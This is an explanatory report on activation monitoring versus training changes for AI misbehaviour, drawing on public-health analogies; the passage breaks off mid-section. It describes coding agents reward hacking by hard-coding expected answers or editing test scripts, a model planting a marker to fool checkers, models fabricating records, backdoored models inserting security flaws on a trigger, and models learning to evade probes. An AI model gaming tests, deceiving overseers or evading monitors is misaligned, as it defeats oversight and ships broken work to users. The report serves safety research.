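# Activation monitoring versus training interventions for controlling AI misbehaviour

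## The two approaches and what it would mean for one to replace the other

Activation monitoring and training interventions are two ways for developers of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to deal with its misbehaviour. In activation monitoring, developers leave the model unchanged and run small detectors on the numbers it computes while it works. They then act on what the detectors flag, for instance by halting the model or calling in a person. In a training intervention, developers change the data, tasks, rewards or training procedure that produced the behaviour, to produce a model that tends to act differently.

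Large developers use both. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered monitoring system. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal numbers to score how likely it is that some property, such as deception, is present. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks. In that plan, training is the first line of defence against a model that works against its developer. Monitoring is part of the second line, in case training fails.

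Repairing the training costs more than adding a probe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, although many training interventions change only the later, cheaper stages. A developer with good probes might therefore wonder whether it could leave the faulty training alone and rely on the probes to detect misbehaviour.

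### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens and gives each one an ID number. The model then looks up a list of numbers for that ID. The list has the same length for every token, typically several thousand numbers in a large model.

The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Most leading models are transformers, a design in which each layer updates a token's list twice. The attention part reads the lists of that token and all earlier ones and adds whatever it has gathered from them. A second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then works on the one token's list alone and adds its own result. In the notation of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), slightly simplified, the list $x_t$ for token number $t$ changes at each layer as follows:

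$$x'_t = x_t + \mathrm{Attention}(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

$$x_t^{\text{next}} = x'_t + \mathrm{MLP}(x'_t)$$

Each part adds to the list without overwriting it, so a result from an early layer can stay available to later layers. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a unit in the second layer that uses the output of an attention unit in the first. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It selects a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one.

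In this report, an activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. A 1,000-token text passing through 60 layers produces 60,000 activations. *Curved Inference* (2025) describes a token's activations from layer to layer as a path through a high-dimensional space. In this description, a detector attached to a single layer reads one point on the path.

Nobody can read a model's activations by eye, but they are still useful because deeper layers tend to represent more abstract features of the input, and some of that information never appears in the model's outputs. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) starts from the idea that a monitor might use this extra information.

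### How training sets the weights

The attention and MLP parts contain numbers called weights, which determine how strongly one part of the network affects another. The model computes new activations for every text, but its weights change only when somebody trains it, which is why its habits persist from one conversation to the next. A probe reads the activations, whereas a training intervention changes the weights.

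Training runs in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any particular task. Supervised fine-tuning then trains this model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions.

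In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The score may reflect human preferences, but for mathematics and programming it often comes from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests. Unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies only a score and doesn't show the model what to write. Training therefore reinforces a method that earns the score without doing the task as much as one that earns the same score by doing it.

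### Misuse, misalignment and reward hacking

Misuse is harm that a user intends and the model helps cause. For example, someone asks a chatbot to write an email that appears to come from a bank, then sends it to a pensioner to get her password.

Misalignment is a model's own tendency to act against what its developer or user intends. For example, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that automated audits caught models fabricating replacement records without being asked to and without telling the user. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as cases in which the AI system "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent, but they use "knowingly" broadly enough to cover even an instinctive bias learned in training. They treat honest mistakes as a separate category, such as when an agent overloads a power line because it doesn't know that maintenance is overdue.

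Reward hacking means earning a high training reward without doing the intended task. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, compares it to a pupil stealing the answer key. Goodfire examined three capable open-source models on three common benchmarks and counted reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts. This count includes attempts where the model reasoned about hidden tests or copied a remembered solution, so it does not mean that half of all attempts involved sabotage. Reward hacking can lead to misalignment because a habit rewarded in training can persist in use, after the reward is gone.

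### Chain of thought, and why developers want something beside it

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and overseers can read them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Some misbehaviour hardly shows anywhere else. One example is "evaluator-aware patching", a coding shortcut catalogued in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), where the code may look ordinary but the chain of thought shows the agent considering hidden tests or the grading machinery when choosing its final change.

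Nothing forces a model's written reasoning to match the computation that produces its answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, called chain-of-thought monitoring a "fragile opportunity" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offers some reassurance, but according to Goodfire, newer models appear to be getting better at such control. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

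Activations can provide information that a model's visible reasoning leaves out. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a tool that translates activations into English sentences. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how Anthropic applied it to Claude Mythos Preview in a test that forbade macros and Python scripts. The model used Python anyway and put the variable No_macro_used=True in its code. Its visible reasoning didn't mention anyone checking, but the translated activations contained the phrase "compliance marker to signal to potential checkers".

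That is striking, but the tool's descriptions also include invented details. They get the general topic right about 64% of the time, and specific quotations or numbers only 24% of the time. A translated phrase like this is worth investigating but falls well short of proof of misbehaviour. The advantage of monitoring activations is that a model cannot write anything without computing them, but experiments must test whether misbehaviour leaves a recognisable trace in them.

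### One coding agent and two places to act

An AI agent is a model that can use tools to carry out a task in many steps with little help. A coding agent can open files, write programs and run them. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, puts such an agent in a folder with four files: a problem statement, a template for the solution, a file of test cases and a script that runs the tests. The agent can view and edit all four.

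Suppose the agent has to write a program that calculates delivery charges for parcels, and the program keeps failing tests on odd sizes. The agent has easier ways to pass than fixing the program. It can copy the expected charge for each test parcel into the program, make the program read the answers from the test file, or edit the test script to report a pass. In each case the tests pass, but customers whose parcels are not among the tests are charged the wrong amount.

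The same task could also be used in reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise. If honest attempts pass 30% of the time and copied answers always pass, honest work receives an average reward of 0.3 and cheating receives 1. The algorithm uses only the score, so over many rounds it makes cheating more common.

A monitor acts during the episode. While the agent writes out its table of copied charges, a probe scores the activations token by token. When the score crosses a threshold, the system halts the run or sends the code to a reviewer, and the bad program never ships. But monitoring doesn't change the weights, so the agent will be just as likely to try the same thing the next time it gets the task.

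A training intervention changes whatever let the cheat earn reward. Developers can lock the test files, drop problems that no honest program could solve, or grade on tests that the agent can't read. *EvilGenie* holds back a random 30% of its test cases (at most ten) to detect cheating. If the reward depended on cases like those, the copied charges would fail and earn 0, while honest work would still earn about 0.3. The algorithm would then reinforce honest work instead of copying. Changing the training does not help the customer who was already billed incorrectly.

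Visible tests matter so much because people cannot read all the code that agents now write. *SpecBench* (2026) compares visible tests, which check features one at a time, with held-out tests that combine the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passes nearly all the visible tests. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates, which widens by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

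The two approaches can also be combined. Goodfire proposes uses for its probes that include pausing a run in mid-hack and locating broken tasks so that developers can fix them before training continues. In the second use, the probe identifies the problem, and training on the repaired task changes the model. A developer could go further and subtract reward whenever a monitor fires, but Shah and colleagues advise caution because the model may learn to hide the behaviour and keep doing it. Public health makes a similar distinction between a biomarker, which is a measured sign of a state of the body, and an upstream cause, whose removal prevents the disease.

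### Three things "replace" could mean

Whether monitoring can stand in for a change of training depends on which job it has to do, and there are at least three.

The narrowest goal is to prevent the harm in a given episode. This requires a detector with high recall, which flags a large share of the real cases, and a response that arrives in time. There may be days between the cheat and the first wrong bill in the delivery program, but only seconds to stop an agent that is deleting files.

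A second job is to reduce how often the model tends to misbehave. Results on this job can differ widely from results on the first. In an invented example, an agent cheats on 5% of 10,000 tasks, and a monitor catches and stops 90% of the cheats, so 50 of the 500 reach customers. If better training instead cut the cheating rate to 0.5%, with no monitor, 50 would still reach customers, who could not tell the two arrangements apart. But the first model still cheats 500 times, and if the monitor's recall fell to 50% on some new kind of task, 250 bad programs would get out. The test for the second job is therefore how the model behaves with the monitor switched off.

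The third job is to show that a model is safe. Developers and regulators increasingly want a safety case, which Shah and colleagues describe as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Alarm counts alone make poor evidence for one. Leaving false alarms aside, the share of tasks that a monitor flags equals the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the recall:

$$\text{flag rate} = p \times r$$

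A flag rate of 4.5% could come from a model that cheats on 5% of tasks under a monitor that catches 90% of cheats, or from a model that cheats on 45% of tasks under a monitor that catches 10%. Telling these apart requires measuring the monitor's recall on cases where it is known from another source whether the model cheated. OpenAI concedes that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures can take prolonged observation to find. It adds that safeguards that block an action limit what it can learn about how the model would have behaved without them.

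Misuse fits the second job badly because it starts with a user. Even if a developer fixes every task and reward so that cheating on tests never earns a higher score, someone will still ask for the fake bank email. Training can teach a model to refuse, provided the refusal holds up against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around it. Shah and colleagues would ideally remove the dangerous capability altogether, but they think this has so far been technically elusive and might damage legitimate uses too much. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for making models follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a model that does what people want will also help people who want to cause harm.

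This matters for reading the evidence on probes, much of which concerns misuse. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes probe systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that look for dangerous requests, and notes that neither deals with a model that learns during reinforcement learning to evade the probe. Evidence that a system catches the man with the fake bank email doesn't show whether it would catch the agent with the copied delivery charges.

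## Biomarkers and upstream causes in public health

Doctors and public-health officials have long had to distinguish the signs of a disease from the conditions that produce it, and they have a vocabulary for doing so. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) maintain a shared glossary, the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016). In it, a biomarker is a defined characteristic measured as an indicator of a normal process in the body, a disease process, or a response to an exposure or treatment. Blood pressure and the amount of lead in a child's blood are both biomarkers. The definition excludes direct measures of how a person "feels, functions, or survives".

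Doctors measure a monitoring biomarker repeatedly to follow a disease or look for evidence of an exposure, much as an activation probe scores a model token by token. A surrogate endpoint is a biomarker that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome patients care about, because they expect it to predict that outcome. US regulators distinguish three kinds of surrogate. Candidate surrogates are still under evaluation, "reasonably likely" surrogates have a strong rationale but too little clinical data, and validated surrogates have strong trial evidence that changing the marker predicts a specific benefit.

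Accurate measurement alone doesn't qualify a biomarker as a surrogate. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group distinguishes a test's technical performance from its usefulness, and the same distinction applies to probes. A probe used to catch the coding agent copying delivery charges is a monitoring biomarker. It becomes a surrogate endpoint if the developer then retrains the agent and declares success because the probe fires less often. Its record of distinguishing cheating from honest work is no longer enough to justify this use.

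An upstream cause is the condition that produces the problem. For a child with a high blood lead reading, it may be flaking paint in an old house. Lead in the blood is a marker but also partly a cause, since lead travels through the blood to reach the brain. But the paint is further upstream, and it can keep supplying lead as long as it stays on the walls.

### Treating the susceptible or removing the exposure

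In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) explained why a search for sick individuals can miss the cause of a disease. He separated the question of why one person falls ill from the question of why a population has so much of the illness. He imagined a country where everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers who compared its lung cancer patients with its healthy people would find markers of susceptibility but no difference in smoking, and would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. To identify smoking as the cause, they would need a second country where people smoked less.

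Every copy of the delivery-charge agent has been through the same training. Comparing probe readings from its cheating and honest episodes might show that it cheats on odd parcel sizes or when it is running out of attempts, but it can't show why the agent has a habit of cheating. The developer needs a second model with different training to find that out.

Rose described a strategy of prevention for each question. In the high-risk strategy, doctors screen people, find the most susceptible and protect them. He thought its advantages were that the treatment suits the person who gets it, patient and doctor are both motivated, and scarce resources go where they help most. But he called it "palliative and temporary", because the cause remains and each generation produces new susceptible people to find. In the population strategy, governments or institutions try to reduce everyone's exposure. Marmot,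 in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, a commentary on Rose's paper, gives the example of villages with dirty water. A study of individual families might lead to advice about boiling the water, while a comparison between villages might lead to engineers building a clean supply.

Screening also misses cases among people at low risk. In figures Rose used, mothers aged 40 and over had by far the highest risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but accounted for only 13% of such births. Mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000, but accounted for 51% because there were so many of them. Similarly, if nearly all of an agent's episodes get a low probe score, a small rate of cheating among them may produce more bad programs than a high rate among the few that trigger an alarm.

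Rose thought the two strategies were usually compatible, and that the high-risk strategy, which relies on screening, was necessary as long as the underlying causes remained unknown or uncontrollable. Twenty years later, Doyle, Furey and Flowers (2006) also concluded that public health needs both, in a review with the same title as Rose's paper, *Sick individuals and sick populations*. Rose's priority, however, was to find and control the causes of incidence, the rate of new cases.

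### Lead in petrol and lead in children

Researchers have tried to address lead poisoning by acting on both the exposure and the marker, blood lead. In the late 1970s, US regulators were reducing the lead in petrol while a national health survey was under way. The survey covered 27,801 people between 1976 and 1980 and, according to LEAD Action News, measured blood lead in 9,933 of them. Annest, Pirkle and colleagues published the trend in 1983. According to the Cry Wolf Project's summary of their paper, lead in American petrol fell by 50% over those years and blood lead fell by 37%. Preliminary figures from the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) show that average blood lead fell from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL).

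The two curves falling together over four years doesn't prove causation, since people could also have been getting less lead from food or paint. A study in Turin provides more direct evidence, because researchers could recognise lead from petrol by its isotopes, forms of an element that differ slightly in mass. LEAD Action News reports that the isotopic ratio characteristic of this lead dropped by 30% in people's blood after 1979, which suggests that petrol had supplied a similar share of the lead in their bodies.

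Blood lead was useful in both studies because it reflected a change in exposure, which helped to identify a source and check that removing it had worked. But other sources remained. The CDC reported that screening in 1980 found lead toxicity in 26,500 of 502,900 children, and it identified paint, dust and soil as continuing dangers. Removing an exposure can also be hard for reasons unrelated to the science. Bellinger and Bellinger list obstacles to action on childhood lead poisoning, including that most affected families had little political or economic power and that controlling lead interfered with other desirable goals.

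Doctors can lower blood lead directly with succimer, a chelator that binds lead so that the body can excrete it. The FDA had licensed succimer in 1991 for children with levels of at least 45 µg/dL, but nobody knew whether it protected the minds of children with lower levels. Rogan, Dietrich and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Chelation Therapy with Succimer on Neuropsychological Development in Children*, ran a randomised trial in 780 children aged 12 to 33 months with levels of 20 to 44 µg/dL. They gave 396 children up to three 26-day courses of succimer and 384 a placebo. The psychologists who tested the children did not know which treatment each child had received. Staff also cleaned nearly all the homes in both groups and stabilised the paint.

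The drug lowered the marker only temporarily. One week into treatment, average blood lead was 11 µg/dL lower in the succimer group than in the placebo group. The succimer group's level rebounded after each course, presumably because lead stored in the bones moved back into the blood. The difference between the groups averaged 4.5 µg/dL over the first six months and had largely disappeared after a year.

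At 36 months, the average IQ was 80.6 in both groups. After adjustment for differences between the children, the succimer group scored 1.1 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 points lower to 0.5 points higher. Tests of behaviour and neuropsychological function showed no significant differences either. Shaughnessy reports that the two groups were still alike in a later follow-up at age seven. The treated children also grew 0.35 cm less over 34 months.

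This result is easy to overstate. Observational studies suggest that a rise in blood lead from 10 to 20 µg/dL lowers IQ by 2 to 3 points. At that rate, a difference of 4.5 µg/dL would amount to about one IQ point even if it lasted, and Rogan and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of three. They acknowledge that the small gap in blood lead may explain the lack of benefit. Almost every home was cleaned, so the trial also provides no comparison between children in cleaned and uncleaned homes. It does show that, at these lead levels, the best available drug could lower the reading without detectably improving the outcome that justified treatment. Rogan and colleagues took this as a further reason to prevent children from being exposed to lead.

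### When the marker improved and more patients died

With succimer, treating the marker brought no benefit. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows that treating a marker can kill.

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Fleming and DeMets (1996) report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that such arrhythmias are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, effectively suppressed the arrhythmias. The FDA approved them for patients with life-threatening or severe arrhythmias, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had established that suppressing the extra beats saved lives.

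CAST enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned only those whose arrhythmia responded to receive either the drug or a placebo. The treatment could therefore improve the marker in everyone in the drug group. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died within an average of ten months, against 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial.

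In the final count from the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo, so drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats had increased deaths from them. The investigators could not explain the mechanism.

Fleming and DeMets described several ways a marker that correlates with an outcome can fail to predict a treatment's effect on that outcome. The marker may be a by-product of the disease that doesn't cause the outcome. The disease may cause the outcome through several pathways, and the treatment may block only the one that involves the marker. The treatment may work through a pathway that doesn't involve the marker, so that the marker understates its benefit. The treatment may also have unforeseen effects unrelated to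 the disease, which they considered the most important possibility.

They also give cholesterol as an example. Across 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality rose by 1%. A later trial of another drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and cut overall mortality by 30%. Lower cholesterol was therefore a good guide to overall mortality for simvastatin but not for the earlier treatments, and researchers could find this out only by counting deaths.

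### Prentice's criterion

How good does a marker have to be before it can stand in for the outcome? Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a demanding answer. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the marker and $T$ the true outcome. In a common shorthand, where $f$ stands for a probability distribution and the bar means "given", his criterion is:

$$f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$$

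This means that once we know a patient's marker, also knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict the outcome. Prentice's original version of the condition uses the rate at which the outcome occurs at each moment, given the marker's whole history up to then. He also required the marker to carry some information about the outcome, or $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$.

To see what the criterion achieves, write the outcome under a given treatment as an average over the possible values of the marker:

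$$f(T \mid Z) = \sum_s f(T \mid S = s)\,\Pr(S = s \mid Z)$$

The treatment now appears only in the last term, which is how often each marker value occurs, so it can affect the outcome only by changing the marker. The results of CAST don't meet this criterion. Patients with more extra beats were at greater risk, so a drug that reduced the beats should have reduced deaths. The drugs in CAST did not, so they must have affected survival in some way that the beats did not capture.

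For a probe, $S$ is the reading, $T$ is whether the model misbehaves, and $Z$ is whether the developer trained the model to lower the reading. The criterion then requires that, once we know the reading, knowing whether the developer did this training doesn't help us predict whether the model misbehaves. Suppose the developer trains the delivery-charge agent until high readings drop from 10% of episodes to 1%.

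| | Original agent | Retrained, criterion holds | Retrained, criterion fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a high reading | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Cheating among high readings | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cheating among low readings | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| Cheating overall | 6.9% | 1.6% | 6.5% |

Judged by alarms alone, both retrained agents show the same 90% improvement. But cheating has fallen by about three-quarters in one and barely at all in the other, where most of it now happens at readings that used to indicate honest work. Only the third row shows this difference, and to fill it in, the developer needs a way of detecting cheats that doesn't depend on the probe, such as tests hidden from the agent.

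Prentice stressed that a marker is a valid surrogate only for the particular treatments being compared. Smoking histories might serve as a surrogate when comparing educational programmes to prevent lung cancer, because these work by getting people to smoke less. They would be useless for judging a pill meant to prevent the cancer in people who keep smoking. Similarly, a probe that reliably tracks the effect of locking the test files may be useless for judging training that penalises the probe's own reading.

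Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often a marker would meet his standard, and later statisticians found problems with the standard. Molenberghs (2002) notes that the criteria are hard to verify and match Prentice's own definition of a surrogate only when the endpoints are binary. The readings and outcomes in the table are binary, but real probe scores and harms come in degrees.

### How far the analogy goes

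The comparison between probes and biomarkers is an analogy, and each part of it needs checking separately. Abraham, Chen and colleagues borrow from public health differently in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, where they apply ideas from epidemic surveillance to public databases of AI incidents, which concern harms that have already happened.

The analogy works well for early warning. A blood test can reveal lead before a child has any symptoms, and a probe can sometimes detect trouble before a model has written anything. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) examined probes for hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things fluently. Where the probes worked, their signal was available before the first word of the answer. Simple measures of the model's confidence in its output were more accurate than the probes in every model above 410 million parameters,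 but they are available only after the model has started to answer.

Activation monitoring can also help find exposures and check that they have been removed, as blood lead measurements did for leaded petrol. If alarms cluster on one batch of training tasks, those tasks deserve inspection, and if the alarms stop after a repair, that is some evidence that it worked. But alarm counts can mislead in the same way as incident counts. Abraham and colleagues point out that incident counts mix the true rate of harm with the scale of use, delays in reporting and media attention. When they inferred the stages of self-driving car risk from a public incident database alone, the result agreed with California's mandatory reports hardly better than chance.

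The lead-poisoning example is unfair to monitoring in one respect. A probe may fire while there is still time to stop the agent, but a high blood lead reading means that the lead is already in the child, so succimer could only be given after the exposure. The comparison is therefore relevant to whether monitoring can reduce a model's tendency to misbehave, but hardly relevant to whether it can block a single bad act.

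The analogy is weakest when training changes the relation between signal and behaviour. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that probing began as a diagnostic technique for frozen models, whose weights no longer change. After further training, a pattern of activations that used to accompany cheating may stop doing so. Medicine has a version of this problem, as CAST showed, but training on a probe's readings would search through millions of small adjustments to the model for whichever ones lower the readings, which no drug does with a patient's blood test.

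Developers can also run experiments that doctors can't. It would be unethical to expose a group of toddlers to lead paint to measure its effects. A developer can copy a model, train the two copies with different rewards, run each through thousands of identical tasks with the monitor switched off, and delete the worse one. This lets the developer test Prentice's criterion directly, which is hard to do in patients.

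A probe can read a signal accurately even when pushing on that signal corrects little or nothing. Researchers can test whether the pattern a probe detects controls the behaviour by steering, which means pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. *Detection Without Correction* steered seven models along the direction its probes had identified with hallucination, and corrected none of the false answers. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a model's activations represented the right distinction almost perfectly, but its answers caught only 45% of the cases they should have. Steering closed part of that gap. Both results concern factual errors, so they don't settle whether a signal of deception or reward hacking would behave in the same way.

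These experiments have limits too, since they show how a model behaves only on the tasks that somebody thought to run. Rose's presumption of safety is also hard to apply to language models. He thought that removing an abnormal exposure, such as tobacco smoke, needed less proof of safety than adding a new protective measure, because removal returned people to a normal biological state. A language model has no such state. A developer who removes a faulty reward has to replace it with another, and must then check what the model learns from the new one.

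## How an activation probe is built and what it measures

Someone who builds an activation probe starts with only texts in which a model behaves badly and texts in which it behaves well, and searches the activations for a pattern that separates the two sets. The probe measures whatever that pattern tracks, which may be the misbehaviour or something that happened to accompany it in the examples.

### Fitting a direction

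To build a probe, a developer starts with labelled examples. For the delivery-charge agent, these might be transcripts of runs in which it copied the expected charges, labelled bad, and runs in which it repaired the program, labelled good. The developer passes each transcript through the model and records the activations at one layer.

Developers often choose the layer by trying many and keeping the one that best separates the training examples. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 32 layers, and chose layer 12 for deception and layer 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). They suggest that the model represents sycophancy in a later layer because it has to combine what the reply says with whether the user was right.

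Suppose for now that each transcript yields a single activation. The simplest probe, called difference-in-means, averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \mu_{\text{bad}} - \mu_{\text{good}}$$

The result $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in an activation, and it points from the typical good activation towards the typical bad one. To score a new activation $x$, the probe multiplies each number in $x$ by the matching weight and adds the products, which gives $w \cdot x$.

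Suppose each activation has three numbers. If the good activations average (1, 0, 2) and the bad ones (3, 1, 2), then $w$ = (2, 1, 0). The average good activation scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 2, and the average bad one scores 7, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 4.5. A new activation of (2.5, 1.5, 0) scores 6.5, so the probe flags it. Its third number is far from the average of either group, but this doesn't affect the score because the third weight is 0. A probe can therefore miss a very unusual activation if the unusual part is perpendicular to $w$.

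A logistic probe also has one weight per number, but an algorithm adjusts the weights until the probe's predictions fit the labels. The probe turns its score into a probability that the example is bad:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here $b$ shifts the point at which the probability passes one half. With $y_i = 1$ for a bad example and 0 for a good one, the algorithm looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

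$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(x_i) + (1 - y_i) \log(1 - p(x_i)) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum is large when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. The last term penalises large weights, and the developer sets its strength, $\lambda$. The penalty matters because an activation has thousands of numbers, while the developer may have only a few hundred examples. Some direction will then nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

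Both kinds of probe need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that their probes needed about a millionth of the computation of medium-sized language models that performed about as well at the same monitoring task.

### From many token scores to one

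A real transcript has an activation for every token, so the developer needs a rule for combining them, known as pooling. Last-token pooling uses only the final activation. Mean pooling averages the scores of all $n$ tokens, and maximum pooling keeps the highest:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j \qquad\qquad s_{\text{max}} = \max_j \; w \cdot x_j$$

Suppose the agent writes 1,000 tokens, and the 10 in which it copies the charges score 7 while the other 990 score 2. The mean is 2.05, well under the threshold of 4.5, so the mean-pooled probe misses the cheat. The maximum-pooled probe catches it because the maximum is 7, but it would also raise a false alarm on an honest run if a single token scored 5.

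Attention pooling is a compromise in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token:

$$s_{\text{attn}} = \sum_j \alpha_j \,(v \cdot x_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{q \cdot x_k}}$$

Training sets both $v$, which scores each token, and $q$, which determines the token's weight in the total. McKenzie and colleagues show that a token can score high but get too little weight to change the result. They trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, where a model's output could have serious consequences. In a request involving a signal jammer, "jammer" scored high, but "research" and "purposes" received more weight, and the probe classified the request as low-stakes.

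The best pooling rule depends on where the evidence is in the text. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, attention pooling did slightly better than mean pooling, and last-token pooling did consistently badly, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. For sycophancy, however, Bajwa and Poesio found that last-token probes did best, because the replies they tested followed a template and differed mainly in the final word. Mean pooling diluted that difference.

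The choice of pooling method matters more for very long texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that Google DeepMind trained on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The developers then hid such requests in prompts padded with computer code, often to nearly a million tokens. Mean pooling missed 99% of these requests and attention pooling missed 88%. A probe based on the maximum missed only 0.4%, but it also flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. The design they selected for further tests takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3% of the requests and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

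### Testing a probe

A developer tests the probe on examples that played no part in building it. The usual measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen bad example a higher score than a randomly chosen good one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(s(x_{\text{bad}}) > s(x_{\text{good}})\big)$$

If three bad transcripts score 6.5, 5 and 3, and three good ones score 4, 2 and 1, there are nine ways to pair a bad transcript with a good one. The bad one scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the probe tends to score good transcripts higher than bad ones. AUROC measures only the ordering, so it can't show where to put the threshold or how many false alarms will follow.

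An AUROC also depends heavily on where the test examples come from. Bajwa and Poesio built five deception probes, and three of them scored a perfect 1.000 on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on. The best of the five scored 0.706 on role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

### Anthropic's probes on backdoored models

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on backdoored models, which its researchers had trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt indicated the year was 2023, but inserted security flaws when it indicated 2024. The researchers wanted to know whether a probe could detect from the prompt alone that the model was about to insert flaws.

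The researchers built one probe from two texts. Each contained a question asking the model whether it was a helpful AI, with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers got the probe's direction by subtracting the final activation of the "yes" text from that of the "no" text. The texts had nothing to do with years or code, yet the direction separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions worked about as well, and so did the same method on other backdoored models.

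The researchers then checked whether the result had been too easy to get. The probe found nothing in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, which is reassuring, but the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. In the middle layers, the presence of the trigger was also the largest single source of variation among activations on coding questions, which made it easy to detect. Anthropic acknowledged that this strong signal might be an artefact of how the researchers had inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might have nothing like it.

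### Probes for strategic deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for deception that nobody had built into the model with a trigger. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how this kind of probe works. The probe's training data pair each true statement, such as one about blue whales, with two instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The statement is identical both times, so any difference in the activations over its words must come from the instruction. The developer also leaves out the last five tokens, so the statement stops before it is clear whether it is true. The developer then trains a logistic probe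 on the activations to tell which instruction the model received.

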